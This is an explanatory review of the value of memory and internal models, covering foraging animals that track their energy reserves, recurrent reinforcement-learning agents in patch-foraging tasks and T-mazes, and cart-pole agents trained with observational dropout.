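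If learning ability takes a lot of resources to develop, a young animal would benefit from developing only as much as it needs in its surroundings. Durisko and Dukas tested whether flies do this. They raised some larvae on a single patch of one flavour of food and others on scattered patches of three flavours, one of them bitter, with the same total amount of food. They then trained 60 groups of larvae and 48 groups of adults to associate an odour with sugar. Contrary to their prediction, the more complex upbringing did not improve learning at either stage. Flies may be unable to adjust how much learning ability they develop, or the variety of food a larva meets may never have been a good guide to how much the adult would need to learn, in which case responding to it would not have benefited them.

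## A foraging animal that reads its energy reserves instead of learning

If learning shortens a fly's life and weakens its larvae, selection should favour less harmful ways of responding to a changing world. Energy reserves may provide one, since they reflect recent feeding and an animal has to respond to them anyway to avoid starving. *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) used a state-dependent model to calculate how much an animal that responds to its reserves would gain by also learning from its successes and failures in finding food.

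### Starvation, predation and an unseen food supply

Their animal tries to survive a winter of 2,000 time steps, each about an hour long. Food is either plentiful or scarce, and the animal can't see which. At each step it chooses a foraging intensity *f* between 0 and 1. Its chance of finding food is 0.7*f* in good conditions and 0.3*f* in bad ones. A food item supplies 5 or 6 units of energy, with equal probability, and staying alive uses 1 unit per step. The animal can store up to 100 units and starves if its reserves reach zero. Conditions have a 1% chance of switching after each step, so good and bad periods both last 100 steps on average.

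Foraging also exposes the animal to predators. The risk rises with the square of *f*, and the maximum probability of attack is 0.002 per step. The risk also rises with reserves, because a fatter animal is less agile. The researchers chose values that put survival near the 50–70% typical of small birds in temperate winters.

An average item supplies 5.5 units, so the animal can keep its reserves steady by foraging at an intensity of 0.26 in good conditions. In bad conditions it needs an intensity of 0.61, which carries more than five times the predation risk. If it knew the conditions and had fewer than 30 units in reserve, it should forage harder when food is scarce, to avoid starving. With 30 or more, it should forage harder when food is plentiful and live partly off its reserves when food is scarce. Knowing the food supply would therefore change what the animal does, and its recent luck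 is evidence about that supply.

Higginson and colleagues compared five strategies, using the best foraging rule of each type.

| Strategy | What determines foraging intensity |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Reserves and the true food supply |
| Bayesian learning | Reserves and a probability that food is plentiful, updated by Bayes' rule from foraging experience |
| Reserves only | Reserves, including what they imply about the food supply |
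| Fixed bias | Reserves and an unchanging probability that food is plentiful, set to maximize survival |
| Pessimism | Reserves and an assumption that food is always scarce |

All five respond to reserves, but only the reserve rule uses them as evidence about food. The animal doesn't have to calculate anything to follow this rule. Selection sets the response to each level of reserves, and that response reflects how often food is plentiful at that level. The probability that food is plentiful rises from low to high along an S-shaped curve as reserves increase.

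### Survival with and without learning

Perfect knowledge always gave the best survival, but in most conditions its advantage over learning or the reserve rule was much less than 5%. At the baseline settings, learning improved on the reserve rule by only 0.04%, or about four more survivors per 10,000 animals. Learning's advantage stayed below 1% in most of the environments tested, including ones where food came in larger, rarer items. It was largest when periods lasted about 20 steps and the food supply differed greatly between them. The researchers could not prove that they had found the best reserve rule, but a better one would come even closer to learning.

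The fixed bias did much worse than the reserve rule when good and bad periods were long and about equally common. We can therefore divide the value of knowing the food supply into three parts, using each strategy's name for its probability of survival:

perfect − bias = (perfect − learning) + (learning − reserves) + (reserves − bias)

The left side is the value of knowing the food supply, compared with always assuming the same odds. The term (learning − reserves) is the value of tracking the food supply separately. When periods are long, knowing the food supply is worth a lot, but nearly all of that value comes from (reserves − bias), which the animal gets without learning. So estimating a variable separately can add almost no value even when the variable is well worth knowing.

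The reserve rule works because reserves reflect the sum of recent gains and losses. An animal that always forages at half intensity would gain an average of 0.925 units per step when food is plentiful and lose 0.175 when it is scarce. After 20 steps, the two conditions would leave its reserves 22 units apart on average, while luck would typically move them by about 10. After 80 steps, the gap would be 88 units and the effect of luck only about 20. A real forager would vary its effort, which would narrow the gap, but reserves would still become more informative the longer conditions lasted.

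The animal also benefits most from knowing the conditions when periods are long. When conditions change very quickly, its reserves reflect past conditions, but a learner has too little time to work out what has changed. Learning has its clearest advantage when periods are moderately short and differences in food are large, because a learner can then detect a change before much of it shows in the animal's reserves.

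### What if learning has a cost?

Nobody can yet measure how much the machinery for learning reduces an animal's survival. Higginson and colleagues therefore assumed survival penalties of ψ for the reserve rule, 2ψ for learning, and zero for the fixed bias and pessimism. They tried ψ = 0.001 and ψ = 0.004, and they call these penalties arbitrary.

They also describe ψ as a penalty per time step. But an extra 0.001 chance of death at each of 2,000 steps would kill about 86% of the animals, far more than the small difference in survival between learning and the reserve rule. The results make more sense if ψ is subtracted from survival over the whole winter. Learning would then have to beat the reserve rule by more than 0.1 or 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, and at baseline it gains only 0.04 points.

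With these costs, the best strategy depends on the average lengths of good and bad periods. The reserve rule does best when good and bad conditions are about equally common and don't change too quickly. Learning does best when periods are moderately short and food changes greatly. At the lower cost, it also does best when food changes only slightly and periods are long, probably because small differences show up poorly in reserves but a learner has time to detect them. The fixed bias tends to do best when one condition predominates, because the animal can then act as if that condition were permanent. Raising the relative cost of learning shrinks the range of conditions where learning does best, so the boundaries between these ranges are not predictions about any real species.

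Perfect knowledge of the present can also be worse than an estimate. Higginson and colleagues tested animals in environments that changed faster or more slowly than the ones their strategies were adapted to. Over a range of these mismatches, learners and animals using the reserve rule survived better than animals that always knew the current food supply. The animals that knew the food supply had the wrong transition model, so they planned for good or bad periods of the wrong length. The proof that free information cannot hurt assumes correct probabilities, so it doesn't cover these animals.

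### Memory in the body and the surroundings

Whether an animal that follows the reserve rule has memory depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and world. If the body is part of the agent, its reserves are a memory and even a hidden-state model, since a probe could estimate the food supply from them. If the body is part of the world that the brain observes, the rule is a reactive policy, and the value of memory at baseline is the 0.04% gained by learning. Researchers who train artificial agents often take the second view and include the agent's energy level in its observation. When a network without memory does well in such a task, the energy level may be serving as a memory.

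In a living animal, reserves and remembered experience usually change together. Higginson and colleagues suggest separating them by manipulating hormones that help regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, independently of the food the animal has found. *C. elegans* worms spend longer sampling a patch of bacteria when its density differs more from that of patches they recently fed on, according to *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*. Recent experience clearly affects the worms, but their behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is stored in their nervous system, gut or fat.

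An agent can also use its surroundings as memory. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes a robot, built by Randall Beer and Paul Williams, that had to compare an object with one it had met earlier. The robot positioned itself according to the first object, so that it could perceive the difference directly when the second arrived. Its neural activity retained information about the first object only when the experimenters kept the robot from moving while that object was presented.

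Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize such cases in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that the page was once unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can remove at least one observation from it without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

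They then trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid using only the current view. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 weights and no path. In another test, the only path was the agent's own trail, which faded over time. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. These experiments measure capacity by the number of trained weights, not by how much information an agent carries from step to step. The fading trail is the closer parallel to energy reserves, because the shortest path gives the agent directions it never had to discover.

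### More food levels and other decisions

With only two food levels, a belief about the food supply is a single number, the probability that food is plentiful. Reserves are also a single number, and the two rise and fall together. The result might not hold in a more complicated world. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, analysed a forager looking for a rich habitat to settle in. With two habitat types, it could use its estimate of the average yield alone to decide when to leave. With more types, the best decisions depended on more than that estimate, but a forager that tracked two quantities did nearly as well as possible.

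The reserve rule can still work with extra food levels if they all lie on one scale from poor to rich, because reserves can still indicate roughly where on that scale conditions have been. A second hidden variable is a bigger problem. In the model in *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, food changes over the short term within longer periods that are good or bad overall. After a recent run of plenty, an animal in a good period and one in a bad period could have the same reserves, but they should expect different futures. The model's animal therefore also learns about long-term conditions.

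Reserves also depend only on the past. In *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, 16 starlings went without food for 16 irregularly timed five-hour periods. For half of the birds, a cue reliably predicted these periods, which their reserves could not have done; the cue was uninformative for the rest. The birds with the reliable cue regulated their weight better and gained less.

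The kind of decision matters even more. Higginson and colleagues' animal chooses only how hard to forage, and its reserves bear directly on that choice. In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) modelled a forager choosing between two options, one more likely to yield food than the other. Suppose that either option is equally likely to be the better one at first, that the better option yields food 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and that the two swap with probability 0.1 after each choice. If the forager's first choice yields food, the probability that the left option is now better is 0.74 if it chose left and 0.26 if it chose right. Its reserves are the same in both cases, so it has to retain which option it chose, perhaps just by staying there.

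The fruit flies that evolved to learn which flavour to avoid faced the same kind of problem. They could not tell from their energy reserves whether orange or pineapple had been bitter, so the reserve rule is no reason to doubt that learning was valuable in those experiments.

Even for a single stay-or-leave decision, finding prey can favour either choice. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* explains that if every patch contains the same number of prey, finding one means fewer remain, so the forager should become readier to leave. If patches vary in quality, finding prey suggests a good patch, so the forager should become readier to stay. Bumblebees adjust their behaviour to this difference, but bluegill fish don't. Selection could build in the right response for an animal that always faces one of these conditions, but an animal that faces both needs some way to tell them apart.

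### Trained agents deciding when to leave

Biologists have a precise prediction for when a forager should leave a patch. According to the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager maximizes its long-run intake by leaving when the patch's current rate of reward falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. If the reward rate starts at r₀ and falls by a factor of e^(−λ) per step, a forager that stays *n* steps and travels for τ steps averages

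r₀ (1 − e^(−λn)) / (λ(n + τ))

With λ = 0.01, this is highest at about 86 steps when travel takes 50 steps, and at about 115 steps when it takes 100. A forager should therefore stay longer when the next patch is further away.

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches and this value of λ. When an agent entered one patch, the other returned to full reward. The distance between patches varied across episodes. The agents had a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, and learned by trial and error without a transition model. They stayed longer when patches were further apart, as the theorem predicts, but on average they stayed 15.8 steps too long.

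Most of this discrepancy came from a difference in objectives. The theorem gives the leaving time that maximizes average reward, but the agents' training discounted future reward. Discounting lowers the value of reward that comes after travel, so the best policy is to stay longer in each patch. With discounting included, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the agents still stayed too long when patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early at 12 metres, so they adjusted less to distance than they should have. The researchers calculated the optimum from each agent's own average reward, so these figures measure its timing and not how efficiently it moved.

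The agents had little need to remember how depleted a patch was, because its colour showed the current reward rate. They might have needed to remember the distance between patches, but the formula suggests that this would be worth very little. If a reactive agent always left when the colour showed that 100 steps of reward had gone, it would lose only about 0.6% of the best average reward, whether travel took 50 steps or 100. Wispinski and colleagues didn't train agents without memory, so we can't tell how much memory contributed.

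The researchers closely examined the LSTM of one agent. The activity of some units rose while the agent was in a patch, and it rose faster before early departures. When patches were further apart, activity changed more between entering and leaving, as if the agent waited for it to reach a higher threshold. The activity therefore reflected both progress towards leaving and the distance between patches. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys behave similarly, although the speed of their rise also changes with travel time. The researchers didn't alter the LSTM activity to see whether it controlled departure. The agents used for this analysis also had sensors pointing in all directions, so they may have been able to see how far away the other patch was.

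*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) attributes good patch-leaving to a learned transition model. The paper compares DreamerV2, which learns to predict the results of its actions and trains on the sequences it predicts, with PPO and R2D2, which have no such model. On four maps, DreamerV2 stayed in patches for close to the theorem's optimal number of steps, usually slightly longer. PPO stayed much too long, and longest on the map where it should have left soonest. R2D2 failed to learn the task.

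Wispinski and colleagues' agents came close to the optimum without a transition model, so these results don't show that an agent needs one to forage well. PPO and R2D2 both had an LSTM, so the results don't show the value of memory either. Fonseca and colleagues trained each type of agent only three times and didn't tune any of them, so PPO and R2D2 might have done better with other settings. As in the earlier study, the colour of a patch showed how depleted it was.

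Trained networks can also copy information from the body into their memory. In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025), researchers fixed a simulated forager's resource level at different values and found that parts of its recurrent state changed with that level. Foragers whose recurrent state reflected lower resources began to approach earlier, which suggests the copy influenced their behaviour.

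An agent can tell from its own reserves that it needs food, but it may still need memory to find the food. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid where an agent sees only the nearest 9 × 11 squares and its own health, food, water and energy levels. It must keep all four levels above half while avoiding predators. Agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died much sooner than recurrent agents. The recurrent agents explored each new arena and then returned to patches they had found, preferring those where they had met fewer predators.

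The agents also had a second training objective, which was to predict their own position. Probes could then decode from an agent's recurrent state its position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Without this objective, the probes did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Training for reward alone therefore doesn't seem to have produced a usable record of position, even in the large arenas where one would have helped. But the probes were linear, so the agents may have stored information about places in a form they couldn't decode.

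## Recurrent networks in mazes: which hidden variables they come to track

The foraging studies did not establish how much information the agents stored or what it was worth. Researchers can measure both in a task simple enough that the value of memory is known and the belief can be computed exactly. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, came closest to such a test. They trained recurrent networks for reward alone and measured how much information the networks' activity carried about the belief throughout training.

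### What a cue is worth in a T-maze

In the simplest task, an agent starts at one end of a corridor, L steps from a junction. Treasure is equally likely to be in the upper or lower arm beyond the junction. At the start the agent sees which arm holds the treasure, but then it sees only "corridor" until it reaches the junction. Finding the treasure earns a reward of 4, while entering the wrong arm or bumping into a wall loses 0.1. Entering either arm ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.98.

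An agent that remembers the cue takes L steps to the junction and then turns correctly, for a return of 4 × 0.98ᴸ. Without memory, the best an agent can do is walk to the junction and pick an arm, which earns an average of (4 − 0.1)/2, or 1.95, before discounting. So

value of memory = 2.05 × 0.98ᴸ

| Corridor length | Best return with memory | Best return without memory | Value of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
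| 50 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

At either length, remembering the cue roughly doubles the return, and nothing in the training penalizes memory. Value-of-information theory therefore predicts that the networks will retain the cue, which takes one bit. An agent doesn't need to know how far along the corridor it is to act well, because moving right is best at every step and the agent can see the junction when it gets there.

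In the other task, Mountain Hike, an agent crosses a map from one corner towards a peak near the opposite corner. It sees only a noisy reading of its altitude relative to the peak. Its reward at each step is that altitude, which is always negative, so it does best by reaching the peak quickly and keeping to the ridges. Many places share the same altitude, so the agent has to infer its position from earlier moves and readings. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing at the start, so it can't tell which way "forward" will take it. Position and orientation both affect which action is best, so the theory predicts that a good agent will track them. However, the exact value of memory is hard to calculate because the map is continuous.

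### Measuring how much of the belief a network carries

Lambrechts and colleagues used recurrent Q-learning. The network estimates Q(η, a), the best return the agent can expect if its history so far is η and it takes action *a* next. At each step the network combines the latest observation and the previous action with its stored activity, and produces an estimate for every action. If the agent then receives reward *r* and its history becomes η′, training moves the estimate towards

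r + γ maxₐ′ Q(η′, a′)

The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it explores 20% of the time. In the T-maze, the researchers biased exploratory moves to the right so that agents would reach the junction often enough to learn from it.

The researchers compared five kinds of recurrent network: the LSTM, two simpler relatives (the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, and the minimal gated unit), and two "bistable" cells designed to hold information for a long time. None of the networks ever received the belief. The researchers computed it separately, using Bayes' rule in the T-maze. On the mountain they approximated it with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about the state, moves each guess according to the agent's action and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observation.

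To estimate the mutual information between stored activity *h* and belief *b*, they trained another network, T, to give high scores to pairs (h, b) from the same moment and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. For any such T, with information in nats,

I(h; b) ≥ E_true[T(h, b)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(h, b)]

Training T raises the right-hand side towards the true value. The method can detect a relationship of any form, including the nonlinear ones that a linear probe misses. In the T-maze, the researchers could also check its estimates against a known limit. The 50-step maze has 102 states before the end of an episode, and an optimal agent visits them equally often, so a network can carry at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, about the belief. The estimates for the best networks reached about 6.5 bits.

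### Return and information rise together

Networks with higher returns usually carried more information about the belief. The table gives the correlation between return and this information, pooled over all five kinds of network and all stages of training.

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Least information in a top-scoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | about 5 bits |
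| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | about 5 bits |
| T-maze, 50 steps, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | about 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | not given |
| Mountain Hike, orientation hidden | 0.60 | 0.62 | not given |

The LSTM had difficulty reaching a high return in all three T-mazes, and the GRU had difficulty in the 100-step maze. In those mazes, each carried less information than the more successful networks. On the mountain with hidden orientation, the LSTM and one of the bistable cells performed worst and again carried the least information. Memory was equally valuable to every kind of network, so the differences must come from how readily each kind learns a useful memory.

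The reason the longer maze caused more trouble is less clear. The longer corridor makes the cue harder to retain, but it also cuts the value of remembering it by almost two-thirds. Raising the treasure's reward to about 11 in the 100-step maze would have made remembering the cue as valuable as in the 50-step maze, which would have separated the two explanations.

The correlations alone don't show that better memory caused better returns, because both tend to rise as training continues. A poor agent may also spend its time in a few places, which leaves less to know about its position and so lowers the measured information. Lambrechts and colleagues partly addressed this by testing GRUs on histories generated by other policies, including one that acted at random. The random policy produces the same kinds of histories throughout training, yet information about the belief still rose, so the networks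 themselves had changed.

### Why five bits when one is enough?

An agent needs only one bit of memory to act perfectly in the T-maze, yet every network that did so carried about 5 bits or more. Most of this must concern position, because the cue accounts for only 1 of the 6.67 bits in the belief, and the agent's place among 51 positions accounts for the other 5.67. The current observation supplies only about 0.3 of these bits on average, because it is nearly always "corridor". A network with 5 bits must therefore get at least 4.7 of them from memory, which means it has a hidden-state model.

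Tracking position was useful to the networks because they were learning to predict returns, which depend on the distance to the junction. The best expected return is 1.46 with 50 steps to go and 3.92 one step before the junction. A network that didn't keep track of its steps would get these predictions wrong, even if it always moved toward the junction. Such errors can also lead to poor actions. A step to the left wastes two moves, which lowers the return by only 4%, so a fairly small error in the estimates could make left look better than right.

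The 5-bit threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a network retained the cue, the one variable that changes what the agent should do. A network could carry more than 5 bits about its position and still have no information about which way to turn. The top-scoring networks must have retained the cue, because they could not have achieved the maximum return without it.

### Adding variables that don't matter

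The theory also predicts that a network gains nothing by tracking variables that don't affect the task. To test this, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four such variables, which drifted at random, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each at every step. An agent could estimate these variables better by combining past readings, but the estimates would not help it do the task.

In the GRU, information about the maze rose during training while information about the drifting variables fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best return. The same pattern appeared in the mountain task for all five kinds of network, although agents took longer to reach their best return with more irrelevant variables. In the T-maze, the LSTM and one of the bistable cells failed to get close to the best return with four irrelevant variables. That bistable cell didn't discard irrelevant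 information even with only one irrelevant variable.

The direction of change supports the theory, but the irrelevant information never disappeared. With four drifting variables, the GRU still carried more information about them than about the maze. This need not contradict the theory, because there is more to know about the drifting variables. The state of the maze amounts to at most 6.67 bits, whereas a drifting variable can take any value, and the range of likely values keeps growing. After 50 steps, the latest noisy reading of one such variable provides about 3.6 bits of information about the best estimate of its value. Readings of all four provide about 14 bits, more than twice the maximum for the maze.

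A network could therefore carry a lot of irrelevant information just by passing on its current input, without remembering anything. Lambrechts and colleagues measured the total information in a network's activity, including what came from the current observation. Their results show that training reduced the irrelevant information, but they don't show whether the irrelevant information that remained was memory.

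Irrelevant history that remains in memory can do harm. In experiments with paired arcade games, Wang and colleagues showed that observations unlike those in training can contaminate an agent's memory and disturb its policy long afterwards. Carrying irrelevant information then has negative value, even though it had no visible effect on returns during training.

### Networks that only predict reward

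If an agent has no decisions to make, information cannot improve its return. Tracking hidden variables can still make a network that only predicts reward more accurate. We can apply value-of-information theory to such a network by treating each prediction as an action and its error as a loss.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained networks of this kind on simulations of two experiments with mice. In both, the mouse smells an odour and then receives a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, except that in the second experiment the reward is omitted on 10% of trials. The hidden variable in the second experiment is whether a reward is still coming. After 2 seconds without one, the probability that none is coming has risen from 10% to about 21%, and after 2.8 seconds it is 100%.

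The networks, each with 50 GRU units, learned only to predict discounted future reward. The belief had 25 components, one for each possible stage of a trial. The best linear fit from each network's activity to the belief explained 61% of the variation in the belief in the first experiment and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training. Training to predict a single number therefore made the activity more like the belief.

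The high figures before training show why a probe needs a suitable comparison. A random recurrent network's activity retains traces of recent inputs for a while, and a probe can learn to read the belief from those traces. When Hennig and colleagues used suitable random starting weights and trained only the final step, which turned the network's activity into a prediction, it predicted reward nearly as well as a fully trained network.

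The trained networks differed from the untrained ones in how their activity changed over time. In the experiment with missing rewards, the belief returns to its resting state about 15 time steps after an odour if no reward comes, and somewhat sooner after a reward. Every trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The best-performing untrained networks took about 200 steps in both cases, retaining information about the odour long after it had stopped being useful.

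In a third experiment, rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, and the networks had to infer the current block from the rewards they had received. The trained networks' activity settled into a different state for each kind of block during the wait for the next odour. The networks again represented situations differently when they looked identical but called for different predictions.

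Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, found that untrained recurrent memory can also support good decisions. They froze the recurrent part of each agent at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The frozen networks supported recall over hundreds of steps, and across a range of tasks they often earned as much reward as fully trained ones. However, earlier researchers had found that agents with frozen networks failed on several counting tasks. The frozen networks' successes still mean that a relevant variable can be present in an agent's memory without training having put it there. A drop in information about irrelevant variables during training, as in the T-maze, is better evidence that training shapes memory according to what is useful.

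### What actions, values and beliefs each require

Hennig and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. Two units were enough to predict reward accurately, but the belief was much harder to read from small networks than from large ones. So a network didn't need a readable copy of the belief to predict reward, though the small networks may have stored more of the belief than the linear probe could detect.

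Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, explain how such requirements are related. A network that has to predict the best achievable return can give two histories the same internal state only if every action has the same value after both. If it also has to predict the next reward and its own next internal state, those must match too. A memory equivalent to the belief must also predict the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that a memory meeting a stricter requirement also meets the looser ones, but not necessarily the reverse. They place recurrent networks trained only for reward, like those in the T-maze, at the level of predicting returns.

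Choosing actions requires less than any of these, because an agent can know which action is best without knowing the value of any action. The 50-step T-maze with an added drifting variable is an example.

| What the memory must support | Cue | Position in corridor | Drifting variable | Average memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Yes | No | No | about 1 bit |
| Predicting the best return | Yes | Yes | No | about 6.4 bits |
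| Representing the full belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | more than 6.4 bits |

What an agent must remember also depends on what it will need later. In the corridor, the cue affects neither the best action nor the expected return, but an agent that forgot it there would have to guess at the junction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, which calculates the least memory an agent needs to imitate an expert. Two histories can share a memory state only if the expert would act the same way after both, now and after any later events that could follow either one.

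In one task from Li and colleagues, a robot sees two binary cues, one for which side of an object to grasp and one for where to put it, and then has to wait. While it waits, it needs 2 bits of memory, even though its action depends on neither cue. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If a cue were going to reappear before the robot had to use it, the robot wouldn't need to store it. Li and colleagues also analysed a standard T-maze and a recall task, and found that the memory required did not grow with the delay.

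They then trained networks to imitate experts in tasks with a hidden variable that could take up to 512 values. In one task, the hidden variable was an object's mass, which affected how the robot's arm moved and what the robot later observed, but never which actions the expert chose. The networks' memory carried at most 0.04 bits about the mass while the robot grasped the object. In another task, the expert's actions depended only on which quarter of its range the hidden variable fell in. Recording this takes 2 bits, and the networks' memory carried about 2 bits. When the researchers also trained the memory to identify the hidden variable, the memory carried up to 8.7 bits about it in the first task and 7.5 in the second.

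These networks came much closer to the minimum than those of Lambrechts and colleagues, but their training also penalized them for every bit they carried, much like the fitness loss that evolutionary theory attributes to memory. Even with the penalty, some networks stored more than they needed. In the task with two cues, they carried about 1.4 bits after the grasp, when 1 was enough. A stronger penalty reduced this only to about 1.3 bits, and the success rate fell from 97% to 70%. In the recall task, networks that had stored three bits still held 2.7 when a question made all but one of them useless. The question came at the last step, so forgetting the rest would have reduced the penalty at that step alone.

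Robot-control models provide a larger-scale test. *Divide-and-Remember* trains a memory only to help predict an expert's actions. On 16 simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate from 17.9% without memory to 38.6%. Training the memory to help predict future observations brought no improvement. A rival method that maintains a fully predictive belief reached 28.5%, though it differs in other ways. Prediction might still help an agent that has to learn many tasks in the same world, because a fully predictive belief is enough for any of them.

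In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent should keep separately from the difficulty of learning to remember it. They gave every agent a ready-made belief from a particle filter and varied only how a network compressed it before the agent chose an action. Across eight tasks, the compressed versions that allowed the best reconstruction of the belief were not always the most useful for control. Training the compression to predict a task-relevant quantity produced large gains when that quantity captured what the decision depended on. But it could hurt performance in tasks where the agent had to seek information, because a compression trained to give the best guess may discard how uncertain that guess is, and the agent needs to know this to decide whether looking is worthwhile.

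## Agents with missing observations: cart-pole and block-catching

In the maze experiments, the task fixed how much an agent had to remember. Keeping the task the same and changing how often the agent can see tests the theory more directly. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) did this in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. They wanted to know how a useful model of the world could arise in a brain, given that evolution selects for survival, not accurate prediction.

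### A model trained only through reward

Freeman and colleagues use a method they call observational dropout. At each step, the agent's policy receives the real observation with probability *p*. Otherwise it receives a substitute from an internal model, a small neural network that takes the previous observation and the agent's last action as input. The policy cannot distinguish real observations from substitutes. If several steps pass without a real observation, the model takes its own previous output as input, so errors can build up until the next real observation arrives.

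The researchers trained the policy and model together by trying many slightly different versions of both and moving towards those that earned more reward in the real task. Training never compared the model's substitute observations with what the agent would have seen, so the model could produce anything that helped the policy, whether or not it resembled the world.

A network that turns an observation and an action into the next observation can become a transition model. The agent's only memory is the network's latest output. When that output carries information about the present state, the agent has a hidden-state model, and it needs a reasonably good transition model to keep that information up to date.

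Changing the probability *p* changes the value of the internal model. In the cart-pole task, a real observation shows the full state of the cart and pole, including their velocities, so at *p* = 100% the agent has nothing to gain from a model. As *p* falls, the average interval between real observations grows as 1/*p*, to 10 steps at 10% and 20 steps at 5%.

### Swinging up a pole with few observations

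A cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. In the swing-up version, the agent must move the cart back and forth to swing the pole upright, then slow the pole down and balance it. Agents could still do this at *p* = 10%, but at 5% they succeeded about half the time.

Freeman and colleagues tested what the internal models had learned by training new policies entirely inside them, then running those policies on the real task. Some policies trained in models from agents with *p* at about 3–5% could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. When *p* was high, the agents did not need a model to solve the task and never learned a usable one.

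Even the useful models had errors. In one, the pole came to rest at a slight angle instead of upright. Balancing is easy because an occasional real observation is enough to correct the policy, so training did little to fix the model's errors there. The swing-up depends much more on good predictions, and the models did learn that part.

For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same size explicitly to predict the next observation. Policies trained inside those models did worse on the real pole than policies from the best reward-trained models. This gap disappeared when the researchers made the predictive models ten times wider. A small network trained to predict has to spread its limited capacity over everything it might observe, which may explain the gap.

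The theory does not imply that a model becomes steadily more useful as *p* falls. An old observation may be good enough to act on for a few steps, and after many steps even a good prediction may be useless. Suppose that predictions matter only from the *m*th consecutive step without a real observation to the *k*th. The share of all steps on which the model matters is then

(1 − p)ᵐ − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹

The table gives this share for a system that moves slowly and predictably (*m* = 10, *k* = 50) and for one whose appearance changes at every step (*m* = 1, *k* = 4).

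| Probability of a real observation | Slow, predictable system | Fast-changing system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 31% |
| 4% | 54% | 14% |
| 1% | 31% | 4% |

The slow system, where a model adds almost nothing at high *p* and the most at about 4%, resembles the cart-pole results. But these values of *m* and *k* are only illustrations, so although the results are consistent with the theory, the match doesn't show that the theory could have predicted the figure of 3–5%. A quantitative test would compare these agents with agents that kept acting on the last real observation. Freeman and colleagues report no such comparison, so the value of the model at each *p* is unknown.

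### Balancing a pole with the wrong model

Agents can also succeed with a model that is badly wrong. Freeman and colleagues show this for the simpler task of balancing a pole that starts nearly upright. Let θ be the pole's angle from vertical, L its length, M the mass of the cart and g the strength of gravity. If the pole is light and moves slowly, its angular acceleration is

(g/L) θ + u/(ML)

where u is the force the agent applies. Suppose the agent uses the rule u = u₁θ + u₂ × (rate of change of θ). The pole returns to vertical whenever u₁ is below −Mg and u₂ is below zero. Any pair of numbers in that range will do.

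The pole's length does not appear in this condition. An agent could therefore derive its rule from a model whose pole is ten times too long and still balance the real pole, even though the model's pole would take about three times as long to fall as the real one. Overestimating gravity does no harm either, because a rule strong enough for the exaggerated gravity is also strong enough for real gravity, but underestimating it could produce a rule that is too weak.

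Freeman and colleagues also set the model's coefficients at random. They looked for a rule that balanced the pole in the random model, then applied it to the real pole. This worked often enough for random search to solve the task efficiently. They conclude that a model can be very wrong and still be useful if its errors are of the right kind, though they note that few real tasks allow such large errors.

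An agent's success therefore shows only that its model's errors don't keep it from doing the task. Value-of-information theory leads us to expect this, since correcting an error has no value if the correction never changes the best action. Fewer errors are harmless when an agent must achieve a wider range of goals, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to achieve many long-term goals must have learned an accurate model.

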